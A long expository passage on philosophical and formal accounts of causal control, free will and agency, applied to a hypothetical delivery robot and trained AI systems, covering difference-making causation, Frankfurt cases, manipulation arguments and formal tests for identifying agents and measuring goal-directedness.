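Suppose the robot estimates that there is a 20% chance that the bridge gate is shut. It turns left, as it would for any estimate below 30%. Only "the estimate is below 30%" passes both the positive and the negative conditional, so that is what made the difference. "The estimate is exactly 20%" fails the negative conditional, because the robot would also have turned left at 10%. "The estimate is below 50%" fails the positive conditional, because the robot would have turned right at 40%. List and Menzies make the same point in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* with a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more. If a patient takes 150 mg and recovers, taking at least 150 mg made the difference, rather than taking exactly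 150 mg.

When the thief steers the robot left, the negative conditional is false for every estimate, because the robot would have gone left whatever it believed about the gate.

List and Menzies count the positive conditional, "if C were to occur, E would occur", as true only if E follows C in every situation that differs from the actual one only in unimportant ways. The conditional is therefore not automatically true just because the robot had the estimate and turned left. It would be on David Lewis's account, because he holds that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself, a rule that List and Menzies drop.

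Someone then has to decide which differences are unimportant. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on ice, which is present one morning in ten. The robot's estimate causes its left turn on a dry morning if the group excludes icy mornings, but not if it includes them. The test is also too permissive, because it ignores remote situations. For example, "the estimate is below 30% or lightning has struck the robot" passes whenever lightning is a remote possibility, though nobody would call it the reason for the turn.

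### "My circuits made me do it"

A sceptic could object that the robot's circuits made it turn, and so its estimate did not. List and Menzies examine the human version of this argument, which has four premises:

1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Any effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
3. Mental states depend on physical states but are not identical to them.
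4. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else at that time causes it, except in cases like two assassins shooting the same victim.

Together these premises imply that no action is free. List and Menzies reject the fourth, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended. Suppose a flask of boiling water breaks. The exact motion of its molecules was sufficient to break it, but the flask would also have broken if the molecules had moved slightly differently and the water had still been boiling. The negative conditional, that the flask would not have broken without the cause, is therefore false for the exact motion but true for the boiling, so the boiling is the difference-making cause.

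List and Menzies apply the same reasoning to experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys reaching for targets. A program used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different patterns of individual firings can produce the same rate, and so can realise the same intention. If the monkey had formed the intention through another of these patterns, it would presumably have reached for the same target. List and Menzies show that when an effect would still occur despite small changes in how its cause is realised, the mental state, rather than the particular neural state, is the difference-making cause.

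Some experiments seem to show that the brain decides before the person does. In 1983 Benjamin Libet found that brain activity leading to a movement starts several hundred milliseconds before people report an intention to move, and researchers later predicted some choices 7 to 10 seconds ahead. List and Menzies reply that finding a neural state sufficient for an action does not show that it made the difference, because the action might have happened without that state. But if an earlier neural state were sufficient and the action would not have happened without it, their reply would not help.

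Kim thinks of causing as producing, as when one billiard ball pushes another. Someone who shares this view can accept everything List and Menzies say about conditionals and still deny that the robot's estimate produces its movement. An engineer has less reason to worry about this, because she wants to know what to change if the robot turns the wrong way.

### Control variables

List describes the related idea of a control variable, which the neuroscientist and philosopher Adina Roskies defines as a parameter that leads to systematic changes in other variables of interest when someone changes it. John Campbell argues that human actions have control variables at the psychological level but not at the physical level. For example, it is easier to get a friend to take a different road by telling her that the bridge is shut than by altering her neurons directly.

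The robot's estimate is a control variable for its turn. As the engineer raises the estimate from 0 to 100%, the robot switches from turning left to turning right at 30%. A single bit of the robot's memory is usually a poor control variable, because flipping it may change nothing or crash the program, and the same bit may store something else after the next software update.

Researchers have to find out whether a trained neural network has variables like this. List's test is whether high-level representations and goals sometimes explain a system's behavior better than its low-level algorithm can. He adds that the demand for explainable AI gives designers a reason to build systems that pass.

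List's conditions for free will are in tension here. The robot has alternatives at the agential level only if its beliefs and goals leave open which way it turns, but it has causal control only if they make the difference to which way it turns. List could reply that the microstates that lead to the other turn are too unusual to count as similar circumstances. The robot would then have an alternative only in the sense that it might, very rarely, fail to do what its beliefs and goals normally make it do.

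### The standby device

The simple test fails when something else would have produced the same action anyway. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used such a case to argue that a person can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and watches him. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him decide in favour. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black never interferes.

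A version for the robot has three variables. D is the planner's decision (1 for left, 0 for right), S is 1 if a standby device sends its own signal to turn left, and A is 1 if the robot turns left. The device switches on only if the planner decides on right, and either signal is enough to turn the robot left:

- S = 1 − D
- A = max(D, S)

The planner decides to turn left, so D = 1, S = 0 and A = 1. To test the negative conditional, we apply do(D = 0). Then S = 1 and A = max(0, 1) = 1, so the robot turns left anyway. By the simple test, the robot's decision did not cause its turn, even though the device actually did nothing. List and Menzies acknowledge that their two conditionals do not work for cases like this.

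Theories based on causal models were developed partly to deal with them. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* describes these theories as descendants of Lewis's that have solved many of the earlier theories' problems. The best known is Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause. In the simplified form that Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

- X = x and the outcome both actually occur;
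- for some set of other variables, if we hold them at their actual values and change X, the outcome no longer occurs; and
- no part of X = x is enough by itself to meet the second condition (which matters only when X combines several variables).

In the robot's case, we hold S at its actual value, 0, and apply do(D = 0). Then A = max(0, 0) = 0, so the decision was an actual cause of the turn. The device's inactivity was not an actual cause, because the robot still turns left if we set S = 1, whether or not we hold D at 1.

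In Frankfurt's own story, Black would step in before Jones decides. To represent this, let P be the planner's initial inclination, S = 1 − P the device's state, D = max(P, S) the decision and A = D the turn. The decision now passes the simple test, since do(D = 0) gives A = 0. The inclination fails it, because do(P = 0) switches on the device, which produces the same decision. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts both as causes of the turn. This matters because the reasons for an action usually take effect before the decision.

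Definitions of causation disagree if the device sends "left" whatever the planner decides. Both signals then arrive, and holding S at 1 while changing D leaves A at 1. On the 2015 definition, neither signal is a cause by itself, but the pair is, so the decision is only part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl's earlier version also allows some variables to take values they did not actually have. With S set to 0, changing D changes A, so the decision counts as a cause by itself.

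Actual causation is also too broad to define control. If the robot can't move without a charged battery, the charge is an actual cause of its turn, just as its decision is. A definition of control has to distinguish the decision from the charge.

### Guidance control

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish *guidance control* from *regulative control*. In their example, a learner driver steers right, as her instructor wants. The car has a second set of controls, and he would have taken over if she had tried to go anywhere else. She has guidance control because she steered the car herself, but she lacks regulative control because she could not have made it go another way. Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

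An agent has guidance control of an action if the mechanism that produces the action is responsive to reasons and is the agent's own. To judge whether a mechanism is responsive, we hold it fixed and consider how it would operate in other circumstances. For the robot with the standby device, the mechanism is the planner, since the device did not contribute to the turn. We therefore leave the device out, give the planner a good reason to go right, and see whether it goes right. The battery does not respond to reasons at all.

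Responsiveness has two parts. *Receptivity* is recognising reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza require it to follow a regular, understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons. *Reactivity* is acting on those reasons, and they require only that in at least one possible situation the mechanism would produce a different action because there was sufficient reason for it.

An engineer can test the two parts separately. She disconnects the standby device, sets the planner's estimate that the gate is shut to 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and records both its scores and its signals. A good planner turns left at 25% and below, and right at 35% and above. If it scores the bridge below the road at 45% but still signals "left", the reason has affected its scores but not its action. If it turns right at 45%, left at 65% and right at 85%, its responses follow no sensible pattern. She would also have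 to vary other reasons, such as whether a pedestrian is lying on the bridge, because a planner that considers only time could pass every test with the gate and still fail the requirement about moral reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man whose agoraphobia is so strong that he would stay indoors even on his daughter's wedding day, but who would run out if the house were on fire. The assumption is false for programs. A programmer can write one line that makes a robot stop when it detects smoke, but that robot may still not stop for a pedestrian. The programmer should therefore test how the robot reacts to each kind of reason she cares about.

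Whoever applies the test must also decide what counts as the mechanism. A planner with its own code file has a fairly clear boundary. If one neural network sees, plans and steers, there may be no separate part to hold fixed, and whether the network passes the test could depend on how it is divided up.

The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is harder to test. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see themselves, based on appropriate evidence, as the source of what it does and as fair targets for praise and blame. Researchers can tell from a log whether the planner or the standby device sent the signal, but not whether the robot has such a view of itself. A language model can produce the sentence "I take responsibility", but it may do so only because its training data contain many apologies. Researchers would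 need to find a self-representation inside the model that responds to evidence about what the model has done and affects what it does next.

However, owning an action may not require feelings. List cites Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act freely because they act from their own "actional springs" and their own mechanisms for responding to reasons.

### The nervous climber

In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His belief and desire cause the movement they give him a reason to make, but he does not let go intentionally.

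This is a deviant causal chain, and it is a problem for any definition of an action as a movement caused by the right mental state. Davidson concluded that the state must cause the movement "in the right way", but despaired of saying what the right way is.

Better definitions of causation do not solve the problem. Without the desire, the climber would have kept his grip. If he is nervous enough, he would have lost it in all similar circumstances where he had the desire. His desire then satisfies both of List and Menzies's conditionals, and it is also an actual cause by Halpern and Pearl's definition.

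The same thing can happen in a machine. Suppose the robot's planner evaluates a plan to drop a heavy parcel to save its battery. The evaluation uses so much power that the voltage falls and the gripper opens. The parcel lands on the pavement, as it would have under the plan, before the planner has decided anything.

Requiring that an intention cause the movement, and not merely a belief and a desire, would exclude the climber's case, because he had not yet decided to let go. But the same problem arises if he does decide and the decision unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. Similarly, the robot's planner could schedule the parcel's drop for ten seconds later, and storing that plan could open the gripper immediately.

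A better remedy is to check whether the action depends on the content of the intention. In normal action, small changes in what the agent intends lead to matching changes in what it does. If the climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, or with his left hand only, a deliberate movement would have changed to match, but the nervous slip would not. The engineer can test this by changing the planned time and place of the drop and checking whether the actual drop changes with them.

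This test still lets some odd cases through. Christopher Peacocke imagined a scientist who reads someone's intentions and stimulates the person's nerves to produce matching movements. The robot's equivalent is a remote operator who reads its plans and carries them out by radio. The drop would match the plan in every detail, but only because the operator chose to cooperate. Ruling this out requires a condition on what may come between plan and movement. Excluding every other agent would be too strict, since the person who maintains the gripper's motor is also an agent.

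A causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan after the movement. Davidson discusses a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man controlled his shot and got the result he wanted, but not in the way he had planned. If a program writes out its plans, an engineer can compare the planned steps with the actual ones, though she must decide how large a difference to allow.

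### When someone else arranged the agent's values

Even if a robot's planner responds to reasons and its movements follow its plans, someone still designed the robot to want what it wants. Philosophers have constructed cases in which someone has also designed a human being's desires, to argue that compatibilist accounts of control are incomplete.

Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for personal gain. In each case, factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision, but he meets the usual compatibilist conditions, since he acts on desires he endorses, responds to reasons and is not under compulsion.

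- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning strongly egoistic.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time.
- **Case 3:** His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4:** He grew up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible.

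Mele's zygote argument reaches a similar conclusion with one case. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the complete state and laws of her deterministic world, and works out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally and does it for his own reasons. The argument is:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible.
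2. In respect of freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between Ernie and someone from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic world.
3. So determinism rules out free action and responsibility.

Mele himself doesn't endorse the conclusion. He regards the argument as a challenge that compatibilists have to meet.

Some compatibilists find a relevant difference between manipulated and ordinary agents. Fischer and Ravizza can say that in Case 1 the egoistic reasoning is not Plum's own, because he never took responsibility for the mechanism that the button creates. This reply works best when the manipulation overrides values the person already had. Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override, and he can take responsibility for his mechanisms as other people do. Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible.

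Another possible difference is that Plum and Ernie are used to carry out someone else's plan, whereas ordinary causes involve no plan. Pereboom answers that we can replace the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and has the same effect on Plum. If Plum is no more responsible in that case, his responsibility does not depend on whether anyone planned what he does.

Michael McKenna starts from Case 4 instead and argues that it is not obvious that Plum lacks responsibility there. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, then it is not obvious in Case 1 either, however strange that seems. List's view points toward the same conclusion, since he denies that free will requires control over everything that shaped one's personality and preferences. The dispute is partly about whether to trust the intuition that Plum is a victim in Case 1 more than the intuition that he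 is a murderer in Case 4.

### A machine with trained-in goals

A machine that gets its goals from training resembles Plum in Cases 2 and 3. Its developers chose the data and the rewards before it had any values on which to base an objection. It also resembles Ernie in that it had no earlier goals for anyone to override.

Suppose two robots have identical code and connection strengths. One got its goals in its original training. The other had different goals until last night, when an intruder replaced them. No test of their present mechanisms, including tests of responsiveness, can tell the robots apart. They have the same control over what they do today under a theory like McKenna's, but the second robot's actions may not be its own under a theory that requires the mechanism to have the right history. An engineer who adopts a historical theory needs a reliable record of how each robot got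 its goals.

The same theory has trouble with routine retraining. If developers adjust a model's goals every month, each adjustment overrides values the model already had, much as the intruder did. The developers' permission to make these changes doesn't make the new goals any more the model's own, though it may matter to a court. A history-based theory might treat an adjustment differently if the model could evaluate the reasons for it, as a person can when someone persuades her.

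Diana chose Ernie's zygote so that he would perform one particular action. Developers who train a model cannot foresee most of what it will do, and it may acquire goals they never intended. They therefore cannot have planned each of its actions in the way that Diana planned Ernie's. But this doesn't make the model any more the source of its goals, since it may be that nobody chose them.

*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) argues that being rational, responsive to reasons and free of coercion does not establish that an agent is the ultimate source of its actions, because a manipulated agent can meet all three conditions. It adds that the difficulty of computing an agent's actions does not establish this either, since actions that are hard to compute are still determined.

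### Computational sourcehood

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, agree that the difficulty of predicting an action does not matter, but they think the method the prediction requires might. They start from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. An astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without following every molecule in it, but some systems can only be predicted by simulating them in nearly full detail. Wolfram thought this explained why human will appears to be free. Selmer Bringsjord objected that it does not follow that the will is free.

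In Krumm and Müller's thought experiment, John is a cook in a deterministic world who might make any of thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists had scanned his apartment and set up a computer, locked in a safe, to simulate what would happen there. The computer correctly predicts the omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom depends on whether the computer had to go through something corresponding to his memory of his wife, not on whether it finished before or after breakfast. If every successful prediction must include such a copy of his thoughts, and John is this pattern of thoughts, then he is the source of the omelette even in the computer's simulation.

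They call this computational sourcehood and try to define it for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine U can reproduce the output of any other machine T, given a description p of T and an input x:

U(p, x) = T(x).

They conjecture that, for most machines T, U can do this only by simulating T step by step. T would then be the source of its own outputs.

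The difficulty is defining "simulating step by step". Let C(t) be the complete state of T after t steps, including its memory. Krumm and Müller first propose that U simulates T step by step if some simple function, applied to U's successive states, gives C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on in order. U may take many steps for each step of T. Textbook universal machines pass this test.

The conjecture can't hold for every T, though. Suppose T computes an enormous prime number, ignores it, and halts without any output. A universal machine could be built to recognise T's description and halt at once. It could do the same for infinitely many trivial variants of T. So Krumm and Müller weaken the conjecture to cover only a large and varied collection of machines.

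They then found that no obvious definition of "simple function" works. If the only simple function is one that leaves U's state unchanged, then U simulates only machines that run exactly as it does. If the functions can do any computation that always finishes, the test becomes far too easy. A machine that only counts its own steps would qualify as simulating every machine, because a function could read the count t, run T for t steps itself and return C(t). Limiting the functions to a running time proportional to the size of the state they read does not prevent this.

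Restricting the functions further excludes some real simulations. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that goes through every step of T but keeps almost all of T's memory encrypted, decrypting only the part it needs at each moment. This machine clearly simulates T, but recovering T's state from it requires breaking the encryption, which no simple function can do.

The last suggestion is to require that the functions preserve structure, instead of requiring that they be simple. In an ordinary simulation, a small change to T's state corresponds to a small change in U's. The clock fails this test because two states of T that differ in a single bit may correspond to counts that are very far apart. But nobody has defined "small change" precisely enough for this purpose, and the conjecture remains unproved.

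The conjecture concerns machines that must handle unlimited inputs. A table can reproduce every move of the noughts-and-crosses program, so by Krumm and Müller's standard the program is not the source of its moves. The same would be true of a robot that had to handle only a short list of situations.

Even if someone proves the conjecture, computational sourcehood would not settle the manipulation cases, because Diana would still have chosen Ernie's thoughts even if predicting him required a full copy of them. Many Turing machines with no beliefs or goals would also have the property, so it could at most be one of several conditions for control.

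*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) also requires the agent to distinguish the contexts that are relevant to its goals, adapt its computation to them, and build structures that direct energy toward keeping itself running. The paper holds that no AI system can have genuine agency, however complex it is, because an algorithm can only imitate it. But a delivery robot that changes its route when its battery runs low and drives itself to a charger seems to meet these added conditions at least loosely, so the exclusion of AI has to rest on the claim that algorithms can only imitate agency.

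## What distinguishes an agent from other systems?

Testing whether a robot's beliefs and goals control its turn assumes that the robot has beliefs and goals. But people also say that water "wants" to run downhill without meaning that it is an agent. Researchers have proposed several formal tests for telling agents from other systems, and the tests give different results even for a thermostat.

### The intentional stance

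Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a system's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what it should do given its beliefs and goals.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems, based on Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. The policy network of the go program AlphaGo picks moves without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a great deal, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights that look arbitrary.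 A thermostat is on the border because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

This approach and McCarthy's give very different results for the policy network. The network doesn't compare the consequences of actions, so it lacks what McCarthy called simple deterministic free will, but people are strongly inclined to take the intentional stance toward it.

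### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of hypotheses. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that takes inputs to outputs. An *agent* hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. If the observer starts by giving the two families equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

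P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over all the hypotheses in the family.

They tested this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons but makes a mistake on an unknown fraction ε of its moves.

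Suppose the object is already moving right, and takes ten more steps to the right along an empty row, toward one of the balloons. An agent heading for that balloon would do this with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 if all values of ε are equally likely. The balloon is one of four possible goals, so the agent family gives the behaviour a probability of about 1/44. (The other goals add almost nothing if moving right never brings the object closer to them.) A similar average over devices gives 1/286. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore

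(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) = 87%.

If there were 40 possible goals and only this one lay to the right, 1/44 would become 1/440 and the probability would fall to 39%. So the answer depends on which goals the observer considers, as well as on what the object does.

The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each family gives to each of six paths, so the family with the lower number explains the path better.

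| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

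For the object that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". The object that switches balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. If agents can't change goals, the agent family scores 92.1 and "device" is more probable. Neither family explains random movement well, and "device" is the more probable label at only 92%.

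These verdicts fit most people's intuitions, but the experimenters chose the four goals by hand. For the general theory, they suggest giving every computable hypothesis a weight that halves with each extra bit of its description. But a device's program can include an interpreter that runs any agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the fixed length of the interpreter, so "agent" can never be favoured by much. To address this, they consider a weighting that also penalises devices for computing time. Because this weighting doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, almost everything may now look like an agent, and they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. Dennett's idea does not determine how large that penalty should be.

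The experiments also give every agent a perfect map and let it err only at random. A robot whose map still shows a demolished bridge would instead make the same mistake repeatedly. The general theory allows for imperfect beliefs like this, but an observer would then have to search over beliefs as well as goals.

### Interpreting any process as an agent

Beliefs and goals together can explain a great deal of behaviour, perhaps too much to distinguish agents from other systems. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers any system that receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random. To interpret the system as an agent, a theorist imagines an environment, which represents the system's beliefs, and a success signal that the system cannot see, which represents its goal. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would have a higher probability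 of at least one success in that environment.

Every system provably has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if an interpretation makes success certain whatever the system does, any behavior is optimal.

A stricter requirement would be that the beliefs and goal fit only this system's behaviour. The systems that meet it are provably exactly the deterministic ones. For example, an environment could supply random temperatures, check the system's output at one random moment, and signal success if the output is what a particular thermostat would produce. Only a system that behaves exactly like that thermostat is sure to succeed. No such environment can single out a system that randomises, because if its policy is optimal, so is a policy that always takes one of the actions it randomises over.

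A rock that never does anything is deterministic, so it passes even the stricter test. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues suppose. Like Dennett, they regard the intentional stance as a choice an observer makes.

The theory does cover how the ascribed beliefs should change. Suppose a robot leaves a card at one of three flats each day. Its goal is for the recipient to get at least one card, but it never finds out whether this has happened. The recipient has a 50%, 30% or 20% chance of living in each flat. The best plan is to try the likeliest flat first and the second likeliest next. On the second day, the robot therefore acts as though the recipient did not live in the first flat and the chances for the other two were 60% and 40%, even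 though it has seen nothing that would change an ordinary observer's probabilities. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*, in which the system updates both on what it has observed and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. They prove that beliefs that change in this way are always permissible for an optimal system with unlimited memory and computing power, but not for every system with limits.

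Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider the system's internal state as well. They ask whether its physical changes are consistent with it holding beliefs about hidden facts, updating those beliefs correctly and acting optimally on them. This test doesn't require comparing how well different stances predict the system's behaviour. They offer it as one example of a formal definition of a rational agent and do not argue that all agents are rational.

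### Would the system adapt?

A test that considers only what a system actually does might count a rock as an agent. If the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, it reduces the flow as well as any agent could. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to the test in *Agents and Devices*. It adds that the test cannot work when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because a description of the behaviour is then as short as any description of a goal.

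"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there:

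0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse should go right. If q changes to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30,

and the mouse should go left. The best choice also reverses if p falls to 0.25 while the cheese stays mostly on the right, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it did not choose. If both numbers change, going right is best again.

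A mouse that adapts to these changes is an agent by this definition. To adapt, it has to know about them, for instance by learning from repeated trials. If someone moves the cheese on a single trial, the mouse goes right as usual and probably misses it, but it can learn to go left if the cheese stays mostly on the left for many trials.

To represent this difference, Kenton and colleagues add *mechanism variables* to a structural causal model. The ordinary variables are the mouse's decision D, its position X and whether it gets the cheese, U. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that represents how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is the number p, the mechanism of U is the number q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Moving the cheese once intervenes on an ordinary variable, while moving it permanently intervenes on a mechanism.

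Mechanisms can affect one another. Changing p or q changes the mouse's rule, so we draw an arrow from each to the rule. These arrows run in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones because the mouse decides based on how its decision will affect the position and the cheese.

### Goals and the means to them

The mouse responds to both p and q, but it cares about cheese for its own sake and about its position only as a means to cheese. Kenton and colleagues mark this difference with *terminal edges*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

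- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

The first test separates goals from means. Suppose the mouse learns that a coin toss will decide whether it gets the cheese, wherever it goes. Its position no longer affects the cheese, so it stops caring how slippery the floor is. The arrow from p to the rule therefore fails the test, meaning it is not terminal. The cheese affects nothing else in the model to begin with, so the arrow from q to the rule passes.

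The second test checks whether V adapts for the sake of its effects. If someone carried the mouse to a random square regardless of its decision, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved. The arrow from q also passes this test, so it is terminal.

Two algorithms use these ideas to find agents by experiment. The first finds the arrows between variables, including mechanisms. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed by intervention, changes the one and checks whether the other changes. After testing every pair, she applies the two tests to find the terminal edges. The second algorithm uses the terminal edges to identify the agents. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected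 by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, D is the decision and U is the utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram of agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision that affects one of its utilities, and its decisions and utilities form a connected group that is separate from every other agent's.
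2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent learns about it and responds optimally.
3. An agent breaks ties between equally good decision rules in the same way every time.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof that the algorithms find every decision shows how the assumptions work together. The experimenter gives the agent a utility of 1 if it chooses 1 and 0 otherwise, so an optimal agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the arrangement, the agent chooses 0. Because the agent's rule responded to the change in how its utility works, the algorithm draws the edge.

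This result depends heavily on Assumptions 2 and 4. Real agents often adapt late or badly, and something that is not a decision might adapt too. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

The first assumption excludes some ordinary cases. If a human and a robot share the same utility, the algorithms count them as one agent. If an agent's decision affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves, the algorithms classify that decision as chance.

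What counts as an agent can depend on how much detail the model includes. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action. The algorithms find two agents here, an actor that aims to follow the advice and a critic that aims to predict accurately. In a coarser model without the critic, they find a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

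### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat built to warm a room will chill it if someone replaces the heater with a cooler (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the cooler, which lowers the temperature further. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent because it does not adapt to the change. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

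Similarly, they conclude that a policy a computer has learned by trial and error, and that no longer changes, is generally not an agent, because it would carry on as before if its actions started to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because retraining would produce a different policy. They think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

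This test can help an engineer learn where a goal came from, but it can mislead her about what a finished system will do. A frozen policy that steers skilfully toward a harmful goal is dangerous even though it fails the test.

A system that kept succeeding after such changes would need to know something about how its surroundings work. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise for decisions that don't affect the facts their success depends on. An experimenter who knows the agent's goal changes the environment in many ways, tells the agent about each change, and records what it chooses. If the agent always chooses optimally, then in almost all such problems she can work out an exact causal model of the relevant facts from its choices alone. If its choices are nearly optimal, she can work out an approximate model.

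The delivery robot shows how. The engineer knows that it wants to minimise its average time, that the road takes 16 minutes and that the bridge takes 10 when the gate is open. She raises the chance of a shut gate, tells the robot each time, and sees it switch from the bridge to the road at 30%. At that point the two routes must be equally good by the robot's estimate. If x is the number of minutes the bridge takes when the gate is shut, then

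0.7 × 10 + 0.3x = 16,

so x = 30. The robot behaves as if it knows that a shut gate makes the trip take 30 minutes.

The theorem does not show that the robot stores this number anywhere, and it requires the experimenter to know the goal. Levine notes that an experimenter who knows neither the goal nor the model cannot infer both from behaviour without further assumptions, because many different pairs of goal and model would produce the same choices.

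### How goal-directed is it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG builds on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it helps to predict behaviour, and measures how much it helps.

To use it, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. A perfect agent would always do what is best for the goal, but a clumsy one also has goals. For every level of success that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

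π(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s)), summed over all the options d′.

Here s is what the system observes, EU(d, s) is the expected utility of option d given s, and β measures competence. If β is 0, the policy chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more and more often. If there are n options, then

MEG = the maximum over β of E[log π(D | S) − log(1/n)],

where the average E is over what the system actually observes and does. In words, MEG is how much better the goal predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms.

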